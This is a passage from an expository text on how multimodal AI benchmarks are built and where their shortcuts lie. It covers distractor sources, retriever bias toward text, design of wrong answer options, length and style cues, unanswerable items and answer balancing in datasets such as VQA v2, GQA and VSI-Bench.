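The repairs reversed the ranking of two systems, ReflectiVA and IBA. ReflectiVA led by 37.3% to 34.5% on the original InfoSeek questions, but IBA led by 42.4% to 38.1% on the repaired versions. The labelling errors had lowered IBA's score more than ReflectiVA's, so a developer comparing the two designs on the original benchmark would have wrongly concluded that ReflectiVA was better.

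The third problem is that most pictures show one prominent thing, so a retriever can match the whole picture without working out what the question refers to. Ma and colleagues placed a second picture beside the original and added a phrase such as "on the left" to the question when both pictures showed the same kind of thing. The table shows how often the initial search ranked the right article first.

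| Picture given to the retriever | E-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 43.1% |
| Original beside a copy of itself | 9.9% | 36.9% |
| Original beside a blank panel | 6.3% | 26.2% |
| Original beside a different kind of thing | 2.9% | 20.4% |
| Original beside the same kind of thing | 3.5% | 14.7% |

The blank panel alone accounts for 16.9 of the 28.4 points lost on InfoSeek in the hardest condition, so more than half of that drop comes from the changed layout. The initial retriever also received only the picture, so it could not use the question's wording to choose between the two halves. The result shows that whole-picture matching fails once a second object appears, but it is weak evidence about how well a retriever that used the question would perform.

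### Cues that identify a distractor

A distractor that doesn't support the answer can still be useless if a model can recognise it without checking for that support. In WebQA, the most obvious cue is whether a source is an image or text. Chang and colleagues report that a classifier built on the language model BERT can predict almost perfectly from the question alone whether the gold sources are images or passages. Image questions tend to concern physical things, while text questions are more abstract.

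A system that infers that a question needs an image can discard the text passages, which raises the share of gold sources among its candidates from about 4% to about 8%. This inference is legitimate, since a person would also look for a photograph to find the colour of a roof. But roughly half the distractors add almost no difficulty for a model that has learned to make it.

Questions in *MERRIN* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search the open web, contain no explicit cues to the modality, so the system has to work out which kinds of evidence it needs. Leaving out phrases like "in the picture" may not hide the modality, though, because a classifier can also learn from a question's topic. A builder can test for this by training a classifier on the questions, as WebQA's builders did.

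Length is a subtler cue. The gold passages for WebQA's text questions average 45.3 words and the distractor passages 38.3, with standard deviations of 12 and 10. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, always picking the longer of one gold passage and one distractor would be right about 67% of the time. Gold passages may be longer because longer passages offer more facts to write a question about. For image questions, the gold and distractor image descriptions average 13.3 and 12.6 words, and the same rule would be right only about 52% of the time.

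Picking the longest of 15 or so passages is still a poor way to find two gold ones, but a trained model can combine length with other differences, such as writing style or photographic quality. To measure their joint effect, a tester could train a source-only classifier to separate gold sources from distractors without seeing any questions, then run it on unseen sources. A source is gold or a distractor only in relation to a question, so the classifier should do no better than chance. If it does better, the way the builders collected the sources has created differences that a model could use as a shortcut.

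A score at chance would be less conclusive, because a stronger classifier might still find cues. A builder could also prevent them by using the gold sources of some questions as distractors for others. If every source appeared equally often in both roles, its length and style alone would not indicate whether it was the gold source for a given question.

### Retrievers that favour text

For some systems, the hardest distractors are those of the other modality. When Chang and colleagues used CLIP to search WebQA's entire collection, every passage scored as more similar to a question than any image did. About 540,000 passages ranked ahead of the first image, so recall on image questions was zero even among the top 2,000 results. When the search was limited to images, CLIP found 91% of the gold images within the top 2,000. The F1 of 21.7 that CLIP and VLP together reached on image questions therefore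 depended on specifying which modality to search.

The cause lies in how such retrievers learn to score. A model trained to choose among images turns their scores into probabilities, and adding the same constant c to every score s leaves those probabilities unchanged:

exp(s₁ + c) / (exp(s₁ + c) + exp(s₂ + c) + …) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Training on one modality at a time therefore does not stop passages from scoring higher overall than images. The difference is harmless when the candidates are all images or all passages, but it can determine the ranking when they are mixed.

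Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, found the same bias in newer retrievers. They started with collections of only chart or slide images, and added either unrelated Wikipedia passages or the same number of unrelated images. Adding images hurt retrieval little, while adding passages hurt it sharply, and the size of the collection can't explain the difference.

They also compared each relevant slide's score with that of a similar but irrelevant passage. With the retriever Jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small, the irrelevant passage scored higher for 53.2% of the queries. This dropped to 12.8% when a written description replaced the relevant slide. In another experiment, they gradually replaced the images in a collection with such descriptions. Performance fell as images and descriptions mixed, then recovered as the collection approached all text.

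Developers can reduce the bias. GR-CLIP, an existing correction that adjusts the scores after training, raised one CLIP model's average ranking score on mixed collections from 9.2 to 36.0 out of 100. Sun and colleagues' method, Trident, trains a retriever with an image, a written description and a combination of the two as equally correct results for the same query. The method compares all three with the wrong results in a single calculation, so a constant added to one modality's scores now changes the probabilities and training can correct it. With Trident, an irrelevant passage ranked above the relevant slide for 11.8% of queries, close to the 10.4% for which it ranked above a relevant description.

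Slides and charts differ from WebQA's photographs. In Sun and colleagues' tests on natural images, several models scored higher on mixed collections, perhaps because written descriptions were easier to match than the photographs they replaced. Pairing an image with a summary also reduced the bias, so WebQA's image descriptions should help a retriever that encodes them with the pictures.

The number of distractors of each modality can therefore make the same question easy for one system and nearly impossible for another. Suppose an image question comes with one gold image, 15 other images and 15 passages. A model that identifies it as an image question only has to reject the 15 other images, however many passages there are. A retriever that scores every passage above every image can rank the gold image 16th at best, and adding 15 more passages lowers that to 31st. The same bias helps on text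 questions because it puts every image distractor at the bottom of the list.

Both of WebQA's folds mix images and passages, so a retriever could score differently on them because it favours text, because it understands pictures poorly, or both. A tester can separate these causes by scoring each fold again with only the distractors of the same modality as the gold sources.

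## Wrong answer options in multiple-choice questions

Many benchmarks offer a list of possible answers because checking which option a model picked is easier than grading a free reply. A wrong option, or decoy, has to look like the correct answer, whereas a distractor source, such as the passage about masons repairing the Torvick bridge, only has to look like it might contain the answer.

A model can rule out a wrong option in several ways without combining the question and the image. Suppose a photograph shows a dog in a park and the question is "What animal is running?" The model can reject "at noon" from the question alone and "a tiger" from the image alone. If "a yak" often appears as a wrong option but never as the right one, a model trained on the benchmark can reject it without using the question or the image.

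### Three rules for decoys

Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, proposed a rule against each of these shortcuts. A decoy should be plausible to someone who sees only the question and to someone who sees only the image. It should also be as likely as the right answer to be correct for other questions in the benchmark, which they call neutrality.

Chao and colleagues tested Visual7W, an existing benchmark of about 140,000 questions, each with one correct answer and three decoys. The decoy writers saw the question and the correct answer but not the image. Chao and colleagues trained a small neural network on different parts of the input and had people answer 1,000 of the questions. Random guessing would get 25% right.

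| Input | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | – |
| Options and question | 58.2% | 36.4% |
| Options and image | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| Options, question and image | 65.7% | 88.4% |

Without the question, the model scored only 3.3 points lower than it did with all the inputs. People scored 75.3% without the question, because many of the wrong options named things that weren't in the picture.

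The options-only score of 52.9% comes from a lack of neutrality. In the training data, a correct answer was correct for 3.6 questions on average and a decoy for 7.2. With three decoys per question, neutral use would have made it a decoy 10.7 times. About a third of all decoys were never the correct answer to any training question. Chao and colleagues turned these counts into a simple rule:

P(correct given option) = times correct / (times correct + times a decoy / 3)

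A neutral option gets a value of 0.5, as does one that never appeared in training. An answer with Visual7W's average counts gets 3.6 / (3.6 + 2.4) = 0.6, and an option that appeared only as a decoy gets 0. Picking the option with the highest value answered 48.7% of the test questions correctly, without using the question or the image.

### Rebuilding the decoys

A single decoy can rarely fit both the question and the image. If the question is "What vehicle is pictured?" and the image shows a train, the only option that fits both is "a train", which is correct. Chao and colleagues therefore gave each question six decoys. Three fit the question and were correct answers to similar questions about other images, such as "a bus". The other three fit the image and were correct answers to other questions about it, such as "in the daytime".

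| Input | Original decoys | Decoys that fit the image | Decoys that fit the question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | 27.0% | 34.1% | 17.7% |
| Options and question | 58.2% | 84.1% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| Options and image | 62.4% | 27.3% | 55.0% | 23.6% |
| Options, question and image | 65.7% | 84.1% | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% |

Decoys that fit only the image are a poor test of vision, because the model scored 84.1% with or without the image. With both kinds of decoy, the image added 14.2 percentage points to the model's score, up from 7.5 with the original decoys, and the question added 28.4, up from 3.3. People still scored 84.1%, even though they now had seven options.

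A model without the image can use the question to discard the three decoys that fit only the image. Guessing among the remaining four options would give 25% accuracy. The model scored 37.8%, so it must also have learned which answers tend to go with which questions.

Automatic selection also creates false negatives. Chao and colleagues removed decoys that were too close in meaning to the correct answer, measuring similarity with a database of word meanings. The similarity score was 0.857 for "cat" and "dog" but only 0.632 for "lady" and "woman". With a cutoff of 0.9, "lady" could therefore remain as a wrong answer where "woman" was correct.

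Better decoys don't help with yes/no questions, because the only sensible decoy for "yes" is "no". The 2015 VQA dataset has many such questions, and rebuilding its decoys raised the image's contribution only from 6.6 to 9.3 points.

### Adversarial matching

Reusing correct answers as decoys can still leave clues in the options. The options-only score was still 34.1% with the decoys that fit the question, probably because nothing forced each answer to be a decoy in proportion to how often it was correct. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced adversarial matching, which does enforce this proportion. The paper presents Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a benchmark of 290,000 questions about film stills, such as why one person is pointing at another. Workers wrote the questions and correct answers but no wrong ones. Adversarial matching then made each correct answer a decoy for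 exactly three other questions.

To choose those questions, the builders used one language model to estimate how relevant every answer is to every question. Another model estimated how similar two answers are, based on whether either implies the other. For question i, with its own correct answer i, a candidate decoy j gets this weight:

weight(i, j) = ln(relevance of answer j to question i) + λ × ln(1 − similarity of answers i and j)

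Both terms are at most zero. The relevance term favours decoys that fit the question, and the similarity term penalises those that might also be correct. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

An algorithm then assigns each question one decoy, using every answer once, to maximize the total weight. Three rounds produce three decoys per question. In later rounds, the penalty depends on the candidate's greatest similarity to any option the question already has, which keeps the decoys different from one another.

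This invented example has three questions whose answers differ so much in meaning that the penalty is close to zero. Each cell gives an answer's relevance, followed by its weight.

| Question | "She is late for her train" | "It has started to rain" | "She has seen a friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the woman running? | correct answer | 0.6, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.7 |
| Why is the woman holding an umbrella? | 0.1, −2.3 | correct answer | 0.1, −2.3 |
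| Why has the woman stopped under a tree? | 0.1, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.2 | correct answer |

Only two assignments are possible. If the running question gets its best decoy, the rain, then the umbrella question has to get the friend and the tree question the train, for a total of −0.5 − 2.3 − 2.3 = −5.1. If the running question gets the friend instead, the umbrella question gets the train and the tree question gets the rain, for a total of −0.7 − 2.3 − 0.2 = −3.2. The algorithm chooses the second assignment because its total is higher.

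"It has started to rain" is a good wrong option for the tree question because a model has to check the picture for rain. "She is late for her train" is a poor one for the umbrella question, but it is the best available in a pool of three answers. VCR uses pools of about 3,000.

Suppose the pool also contains "She is rushing to catch a train", with a relevance of 0.9 to the running question. VCR used λ = 0.1 for its answers. If the similarity model rates this answer 0.999 similar to the correct one, the penalty is 0.7 and the answer's weight is −0.1 − 0.7 = −0.8, lower than that of either alternative. If the model rates it only 0.9 similar, its weight is about −0.3, and this second correct answer becomes the preferred decoy. To choose λ, the builders had workers answer 100 questions at each of several settings and picked one where people were right about 90% of the time.

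Equal reuse makes the correct answer impossible to recognise from its own wording. Each answer appears four times, once as the correct option and three times as a decoy:

P(correct given option) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

This is also the chance score with four options. An option's length and style don't show whether it is correct either, as with sources that serve equally often as gold sources and distractors. A model might still gain a little by comparing the four options, but BERT trained on the options alone scored only 27.6%. On four earlier benchmarks about video clips, where chance was 20%, scores on the same test ranged from 33.8% to 45.8%.

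Adversarial matching is less effective at satisfying the two plausibility rules. On VCR, BERT scored 53.8% with the question and options but no image. The model introduced in the VCR paper scored 63.8% with the image, question and options, and 48.3% without the question. Borrowed answers probably don't fit a new question or scene as well as the answer written for it.

### Adding more options

A simpler measure is to add more wrong options. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) revised the college-level benchmark MMMU by dropping questions that text-only models could answer and raising the usual number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the new wrong options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed them twice. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.7% with the original options to 54.0% with the longer lists.

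Part of that fall comes from the lower odds of a lucky guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest:

score = k + (1 − k) × chance

Random choice scored 24.9% on the shorter lists and 12.8% on the longer ones. GPT-4o's original score implies that k is 53%, which predicts a score of 59.0% on the longer lists. Fewer lucky guesses therefore account for about 5.7 of the 10.7 points lost. The remaining 5 points may have been lost because the added wrong options led the model to change answers it had previously got right.

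Extra options don't help if a model can recognise them as extras. If six new decoys share a style that the original four options lack, a model can discard all six and choose among the original four.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, looked for such cues by training a small language model on the options without the questions. The model scored 39% on MMLU, a text benchmark with four options per question, where chance is 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo, and where chance is 10%. Relative to chance, the correct option was therefore easier to pick out on MMLU-Pro. Without this training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro, so a model may need training on the benchmark's options before it can use these cues.

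The trained model also scored 51% on MMMU-Pro without the question or image, but this figure is harder to interpret. Chandak and colleagues combined the standard questions with screenshot versions of the same questions. For benchmarks without training data, they split the test items randomly in half. If they did so here, about half the held-out items also appeared in the training half in their other version, and a model could have scored about 56% by memorizing those answers and guessing the rest.

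### Style and length

Machine-written decoys seem to have a recognisable style. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that decoys written by different language models resemble one another but generally don't resemble decoys written by people. If a person wrote the correct answer and a model wrote the decoys, the difference in style can reveal the answer.

Benchmark builders try to keep decoys from standing out through the prompts they give the model that writes them. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) instructs the model to match the correct answer's style and structure and to avoid wordier decoys. The decoys in *SUREON* (2026), a surgical video benchmark, had come out shorter than the correct answers, so its builders tried to fix this by rewriting them with a mixture of language models.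 They then tested a model that had the question and options but no video. It scored 40.1% with three decoys and 27.7% with six, where chance is 25% and 14.3%. Doubling the decoys therefore reduced the margin over chance only from 15.1 to 13.4 points. Medical knowledge may account for some of that margin, since the model could read the question.

*EGOSTREAM* (2026), which tests memory of first-person video, had more success with wrong options matched in length and sentence structure. The correct answer was longer than all the other options in 12.4% of its questions, and the tested model picked an option longer than all the others 12.1% of the time. Without the video, a model scored between 21% and 28% in every category except social questions, where it scored 35%.

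Matching the lengths of options matters even for models that have never trained on the benchmark, because many models prefer long options. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) wrote longer and shorter versions of the options for questions about birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food. The table shows results for birds, with options that described a species without naming it.

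| Options | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All long | 71.2% | 65.3% |
| All short | 62.8% | 54.5% |
| Correct option short, decoys long | 45.2% | 54.5% |
| Correct option long, decoys short | 92.8% | 80.0% |

The high scores in the last row partly reflect the extra detail, since a longer description of the right bird gives the model more to check against the picture. The row with long decoys is better evidence of a preference for length, because the extra detail should have made the decoys easier to reject, but GPT-4o scored almost 18 points lower than when all options were short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same in both cases. In further tests, the preference for long options grew stronger when the images were blurred.

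Builders can also filter out decoys that a model detects without the image, but other models may detect different cues. *SugarCrepe* (2023) tests whether a model can choose a true caption over a false one. It used ChatGPT to write more fluent false captions than earlier rule-based ones like "The park is playing in the boy", then filtered the pairs with models that score grammar and common sense.

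*A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) checked the result of this filtering. Without the images, the grammar model used for filtering scored 52.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two other models from the same family scored about 68%, and a different language model scored 79.5%.

Length was one of the remaining cues. Some false captions add an object or a property to the true one. Each extra word lowers the probability a language model assigns to the whole caption, so picking the more probable caption usually means picking the shorter one. Picking the caption to which Llama 2 assigned the higher probability, without using the images, was right for 92–94% of these pairs, compared with 68–77% for CLIP, which had the images.

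### Unanswerable questions

Some benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the evidence. Their builders often make unanswerable items by altering answerable ones, for example by deleting the correct option. The alteration can reveal which items are unanswerable.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured this on several benchmarks. They gave a vision-language model either the text or the image of each item, then trained a small classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether the item was answerable. They report AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random answerable item above a random unanswerable one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

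| Items | How the builders made them unanswerable | AUROC from the text | AUROC from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, missing option | Removed the correct option | 100.0% | 49.8% |
| MM-UPD, incompatible question | Paired the question with an unrelated image | 50.0% | 84.0% |
| TUBench, tables | Blanked out cells in the picture of a table | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| VAD-R | Wrote questions that the unedited photograph can't answer | 48.1% | 47.2% |

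In each altered set, the classifier used the cue in the part the builders had changed. The text included the answer options, so the perfect score on the missing-option items may come from the list of options rather than the wording of the questions.

VAD-R is He and Chen's own benchmark. A language model wrote 30,386 questions about natural photographs, and a text-only classifier then removed those it could easily classify as answerable or unanswerable, leaving 8,357. Another model checked the 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions in this set against the photographs and confirmed that 926 were unanswerable. He and Chen added 926 answerable questions.

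The near-chance results for VAD-R are weaker evidence than they look. The final text classifier used the same underlying model as the filter, and findings from SugarCrepe suggest that a different model might still find cues. He and Chen also trained and tested the final classifier on only 300 questions, compared with 5,537 for MM-UPD's missing-option items.

VAD-R also leaves out the "unanswerable" option that many such tests include, because that option is a hint. Eight open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable questions when the prompt asked whether they could be answered from the image. When given only the question and image, the models declined to answer 11.4% of them.

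### Training on hard negatives

Developers also use hard negatives in training, to teach models finer visual distinctions. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) used CompHall, a set of 2,860 questions about positions, colours, counts and the relation between a whole and its parts, to test whether this works. Each question has one decoy close to the correct answer and one further from it. For instance, if a person is to the right of a car, the close decoy is "left of" and the further one is "above".

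Some of these decoys break the rule that decoys should be plausible given the question. One part-whole question has the correct option "The man is wearing the pants" and the decoy "The pants is wearing the man". On 500 more questions of this type, six models scored 66–95% when a plain grey image replaced the photograph.

Chodavarapu fine-tuned three models, three times each, on 1,996 CompHall questions. The training rewarded a model for rating the correct answer above both decoys. The table shows average accuracy before and after training on CompHall's test questions and on the spatial questions in CV-Bench, which have different writers and images.

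| Model | CompHall with image | CompHall without image | CV-Bench spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.5% → 51.1% | 39.2% → 44.6% | 57.6% → 60.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.0% → 59.8% | 39.0% → 42.6% | 62.8% → 85.9% |
| Idefics2-8B | 52.2% → 52.6% | 45.9% → 48.8% | 63.8% → 69.8% |

On CompHall, only LLaVA-NeXT improved significantly with the image. The other two models gained more without the image than with it, so they had mainly learned patterns in the text. The decoys seem to have added little to LLaVA-1.5's training. A single run that used only the correct answers reached 51.3% on CompHall, compared with 51.5% for the matching run that also used the decoys.

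All three models improved on CV-Bench, which suggests that some of the learning carries over to differently built questions. These questions have two options, and Chodavarapu asked each question with the options in both orders because some models favour the option in a particular position. With the original order alone, LLaVA-1.5's gain would have looked twice as large and Idefics2's would have almost disappeared. The gains came mostly from the spatial training questions, since training on the other types alone added only 0 to 3.3 points.

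The improvement was much smaller when the format changed. On true/false statements about spatial relations, the largest gain was about 3 points, for LLaVA-NeXT after training on spatial questions only. LLaVA-1.5 also became more likely to say that absent objects were present. On the hardest part of a test where half the correct answers are "yes", its share of "yes" answers rose from 43% to 62%.

In one experiment, Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-NeXT only on spatial questions whose correct answer was "left" or "right", with "above" and "below" appearing only as wrong options. Accuracy on CV-Bench's above/below questions rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions. On CompHall's above/below questions, accuracy fell from 46.3% to 41.5%. This experiment comes close to testing the models on a separately mined set of decoys for the same questions,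 which Chodavarapu didn't do.

Chodavarapu suggests that the model had learned to reject "above" and "below" because they were never correct in training. This would hurt it on CompHall, where the decoys can include "left" and "right", but not on CV-Bench, where both options come from the same pair. The CompHall result comes from only 41 questions, and Chodavarapu did not test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the model used the same shortcut that Chao and colleagues found in Visual7W, where a third of the decoys were never correct answers in training.

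## Balancing answers within each question category

Better wrong options can't help when a question has no options, or when the only sensible answers are "yes" and "no". In these cases, builders address the answer prior directly by balancing, which means adding, removing or replacing questions until the answers within a category are about equally common.

Balancing flattens P(answer | category). With k possible answers, perfect balance gives each a probability of 1/k, so the majority baseline falls to 1/k. Always answering "yes" to yes/no questions then scores 50%, and always answering "red" in a category of ten colours scores 10%.

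How much this achieves depends on the group within which the builder evens out the answers.

| Group | What the builder flattens | A clue that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | P(answer) | "Is there a clock" suggests "yes" |
| Category | P(answer given category) | A fire engine suggests "red" |
| Category and object | P(answer given category and object) | An unripe banana suggests "green" |

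Balancing answers over the whole dataset is the weakest form of balancing. Suppose a test combines two question types from the 2015 VQA dataset, with 19 "Is there a clock" questions (98% "yes") for every 48 "Is the man standing" questions (69% "no"). "Yes" and "no" are then equally common overall, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, but a model that uses only the opening words of each question scores 77%.

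Builders often report the evenness of the answers as entropy:

entropy = − sum over answers of P(answer) × log₂ P(answer)

A yes/no category whose answers are split 50/50 has an entropy of 1 bit, while one split 98/2 has 0.14 bits. For k equally common answers, the entropy is log₂ k.

### A second image for each question

Goyal and colleagues balanced the 2015 dataset at the finest level possible, that of the individual question. The result is VQA v2. For each question and its image, they proceeded as follows:

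1. Software found the 24 images most similar to the original, using the internal features of an image-recognition network.
2. A worker saw these images with the question and its answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. For "What is the woman doing?", the new image had to contain a woman.
3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new image, and their most common reply became its correct answer.

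A question-only model can't distinguish the two images in a pair because its only input is the question they share, such as "What colour is the fire hydrant?"

| Image | Correct answer | Model that answers "red" | Model that answers "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red hydrant | red | ✓ | ✗ |
| Yellow hydrant | yellow | ✗ | ✓ |

Either model gets one of the two right. Guessing at random doesn't help, since the expected score on the pair is

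(P(model answers "red") + P(model answers "yellow")) / 2

and the two probabilities add up to at most 1. The question-only model therefore scores at most 50%, however much it knows about fire hydrants. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, a model that always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero.

In practice the ceiling is higher, because some questions don't have two images with different answers. Workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions. For about 9% of the rest, the ten new answers produced the same correct answer as before. Out of 100 original questions, 22 have one image, about 7 have two images with the same answer, and about 71 have two images with different answers. That makes 178 items, of which the best possible question-only model could get 22 + 14 + 71 = 107 right, or 60%.

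The missing pairs are also concentrated among the questions where the shortcut is strongest. Workers often gave up when the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. Goyal and colleagues note that their photo collection may have no image that gives "Is the woman flying?" an answer other than "no". Showing workers more than 24 images might have helped with some questions, but not when the collection had no suitable image.

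VQA v2 has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the original. The entropy of the answers, averaged over question types, rose by 56%. The split between "yes" and "no" became much more even, though some answers to open questions were still more common than others. For example, "baseball" replaced "tennis" as the most common answer to questions about sports, but the two together made up a smaller share of the answers than before.

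Goyal and colleagues then tested a question-only model and three models that also use images. The first image model in the table has a similar design to the question-only model. The last two columns show results for models trained on balanced data. The first of these columns uses a training set about as large as the original, and the second uses the full balanced set, which is about twice that size.

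| Model | Old training, old test | Old training, balanced test | Balanced training, same size | Balanced training, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| Similar design, with image | 54.4% | 47.6% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

All the models trained on the old data lost 6 to 7 points on the balanced test. Goyal and colleagues take this as confirmation that the image models had relied on patterns in the questions. MCB's results support that reading, since it lost 10.8 points on yes/no questions and only about 3 on the others. But some of the loss may have occurred because the two images in a pair look alike, so the new test also requires finer vision.

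The image model outscored a question-only model of similar design by 6.2 points on both the old test and the balanced one, so balancing the test did not by itself increase the benefit of using the image. The gap grew to 7.8 points when the models were trained on the same amount of balanced data instead, because the image model improved while the question-only model's score stayed the same.

Scoring by pairs also shows how often a model's answer fails to change with the image. After training on the old data, HieCoAtt gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of the pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. After training on balanced data, it still gave the same answer in 49.4% of the pairs and got both right in 17.7%.

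### Removing questions with common answers

A builder who has far more questions than needed can balance by discarding some. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, did this with 22 million questions that software had written about 113,000 photographs. They objected that VQA v2 left the answers to open questions largely unbalanced and failed to cover 29% of the questions. (That figure matches the 22 questions without a second image and the 7 with an unchanged answer in every 100.)

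The software worked from scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph with their properties and relations, so it could assign each question to two groups according to its subject. For example, "What colour is the apple?" belongs to the global group "colour" and the local group "apple colour". Hudson and Manning smoothed the answer distributions in the global groups first and then in the local ones.

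Within a group, the procedure sorts the answers from most to least common. It starts with the most common answer as the "head" and the rest as the "tail", and removes head questions at random until the ratio of head to tail is below a set limit. It then moves the next answer into the head and repeats the process. It also limits the ratio between neighbouring answers so that their order never changes; for example, if "red" was the most common colour for apples before balancing, it still is afterwards.

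The invented counts below show what a builder gains and loses by stopping short of a uniform distribution.

| "What colour is the apple?" | Original | Smoothed, order kept | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 800 | 160 | 20 |
| Green | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Yellow | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Brown | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Questions kept | 1,000 | 340 | 80 |
| Majority baseline | 80% | 47% | 25% |
| Entropy | 0.98 bits | 1.71 bits | 2 bits |

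Hudson and Manning kept the order so that the data would still reflect real-world tendencies. The table also suggests a practical reason, since the rarest answer determines how many questions a uniform group can keep. In GQA itself, smoothing raised the entropy of the answers by 72%. The dataset had 1.7 million questions left after smoothing, the removal of near-duplicates, and some control over question types.

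Guessing became less accurate but still worked. Always giving the most common answer in the global group scored 28.9%, and using the local group instead scored 31.3%. A question-only neural network scored 41.1%, almost 10 points more than the local rule, so the wording contained clues beyond the category and the object. Adding image features raised the score to 46.6%, the best model reached 54.1%, and people scored 89.3%.

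The question-only network scored 61.9% on questions with two possible answers and 22.7% on open ones. Always giving the most common answer works poorly on the two-answer group, which includes questions such as "Is it red or green?" that state both candidates.

Later benchmarks have used the same method with other groups of questions. *AGQA* (2021), a video benchmark, balances answers within each type of reasoning and then within each concept of that type. For example, it balances all questions about whether something exists, then those about whether someone takes a dish and a picture. Together with a step that evens out question structures, this reduced 192 million questions to 3.9 million. Even so, most of one leading model's improvement came from patterns in the language.

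*ReasonVQA* (2025) groups questions by the property they ask about, keeps only the ten most common answers in each group, and repeatedly smooths the distribution of those answers. Dropping the rare answers keeps more questions in the dataset, because the counts of the other answers don't have to be cut to match a very small one. However, a model that has learned the ten answers can guess at least one in ten correctly on average.

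### The answer "2" in VSI-Bench

The excess of "2" among VSI-Bench's counting answers came at least partly from an attempt to make the test harder. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) left out every kind of object that appears only once in a room, since counting one thing seemed too easy. Many of the remaining kinds appear twice. The researchers did balance the multiple-choice tasks by spreading the correct answers evenly over the option letters.

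They also published a majority baseline for each task. Seven of the twelve open models they tested scored below it on average.

For counting, the baseline is higher than the share of "2" because the scoring gives partial credit. It first computes the relative error:

relative error = |model's answer − correct answer| / correct answer

The score is then the share of ten tolerances (50%, 45%, 40% and so on down to 5%) that exceed this error. If the correct answer is 3 and the model answers 2, the error is 33%. Four tolerances are larger, so the score is 0.4. If the correct answer is 4 and the model again answers 2, the error is exactly 50%. No tolerance exceeds that, so the score is 0.

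According to *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of the benchmark, "2" is the answer to 53% of the counting questions, and always answering "2" scores 62.1%. Partial credit would explain the 9 points above 53% if about 23% of the correct answers were "3" and answering "2" earned 0.4 of a point on each of those questions (0.23 × 0.4 ≈ 0.09).

With such scoring, a constant answer can still score above 1/k when all k answers are equally common. If 1, 2, 3 and 4 were equally common, always answering "3" would earn full credit on a quarter of the questions and half credit on another quarter, for a total of 37.5%. A builder should therefore look for the constant answer that scores highest under the benchmark's scoring rule, which may not be the most common one.

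*ReVSI* reduced the skew by bringing back objects that appear once, if they were of a kind that often comes in groups, such as pillows, and by adding questions about the total number of two kinds of object. The baseline fell only to 52.2%.

| Counting questions | VSI-Bench | ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer every time | 62.1% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3% | 60.1% |
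| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0% | 46.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.9% | 43.8% |

On the original questions, the two open models in the last rows seemed far better at counting than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On the rebuilt questions, they scored below the constant answer. Balancing alone can't explain this reversal, because *ReVSI* also corrected wrong counts and made sure that each answer fitted the frames a model received.

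A further experiment supports the idea that some models defaulted to a particular number. *ReVSI* paired the counting questions with completely black videos, so the only right answer was "0". GPT-5.2 gave it 99.2% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B every time. InternVL3.5-38B gave it 1.2% of the time, and *ReVSI* describes the InternVL3.5 models as consistently answering "2". But Qwen3-VL-32B still often counted objects it had not been shown, answering "0" in only 50.5% of cases when the video showed the room without the frames containing the objects in question.

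When a model gives the same answer to every question without any visual evidence, its score is partly luck. In the October 2026 study of 3D reasoning, models fell back on constant answers when they had no images. One task had two possible answers, one of which was right 77% of the time. One model always gave that answer and scored 77%, while the other two always gave the opposite and scored 23%. With balanced answers, all three would have scored 50%, leaving no gap that could be mistaken for a difference in skill.

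Spreading the answers more widely doesn't always lower the baseline. For distances between objects, *ReVSI* removed everything under a metre and added more long distances, yet the score for always giving the most common answer rose from 32.0% to 40.1%. Scoring by relative error may explain this. A guess of 2 metres is off by 300% when the true distance is half a metre, but only by 33% when it is 3 metres, so removing short distances removes the cases where a constant guess has the largest relative error.

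### When the object gives the answer away

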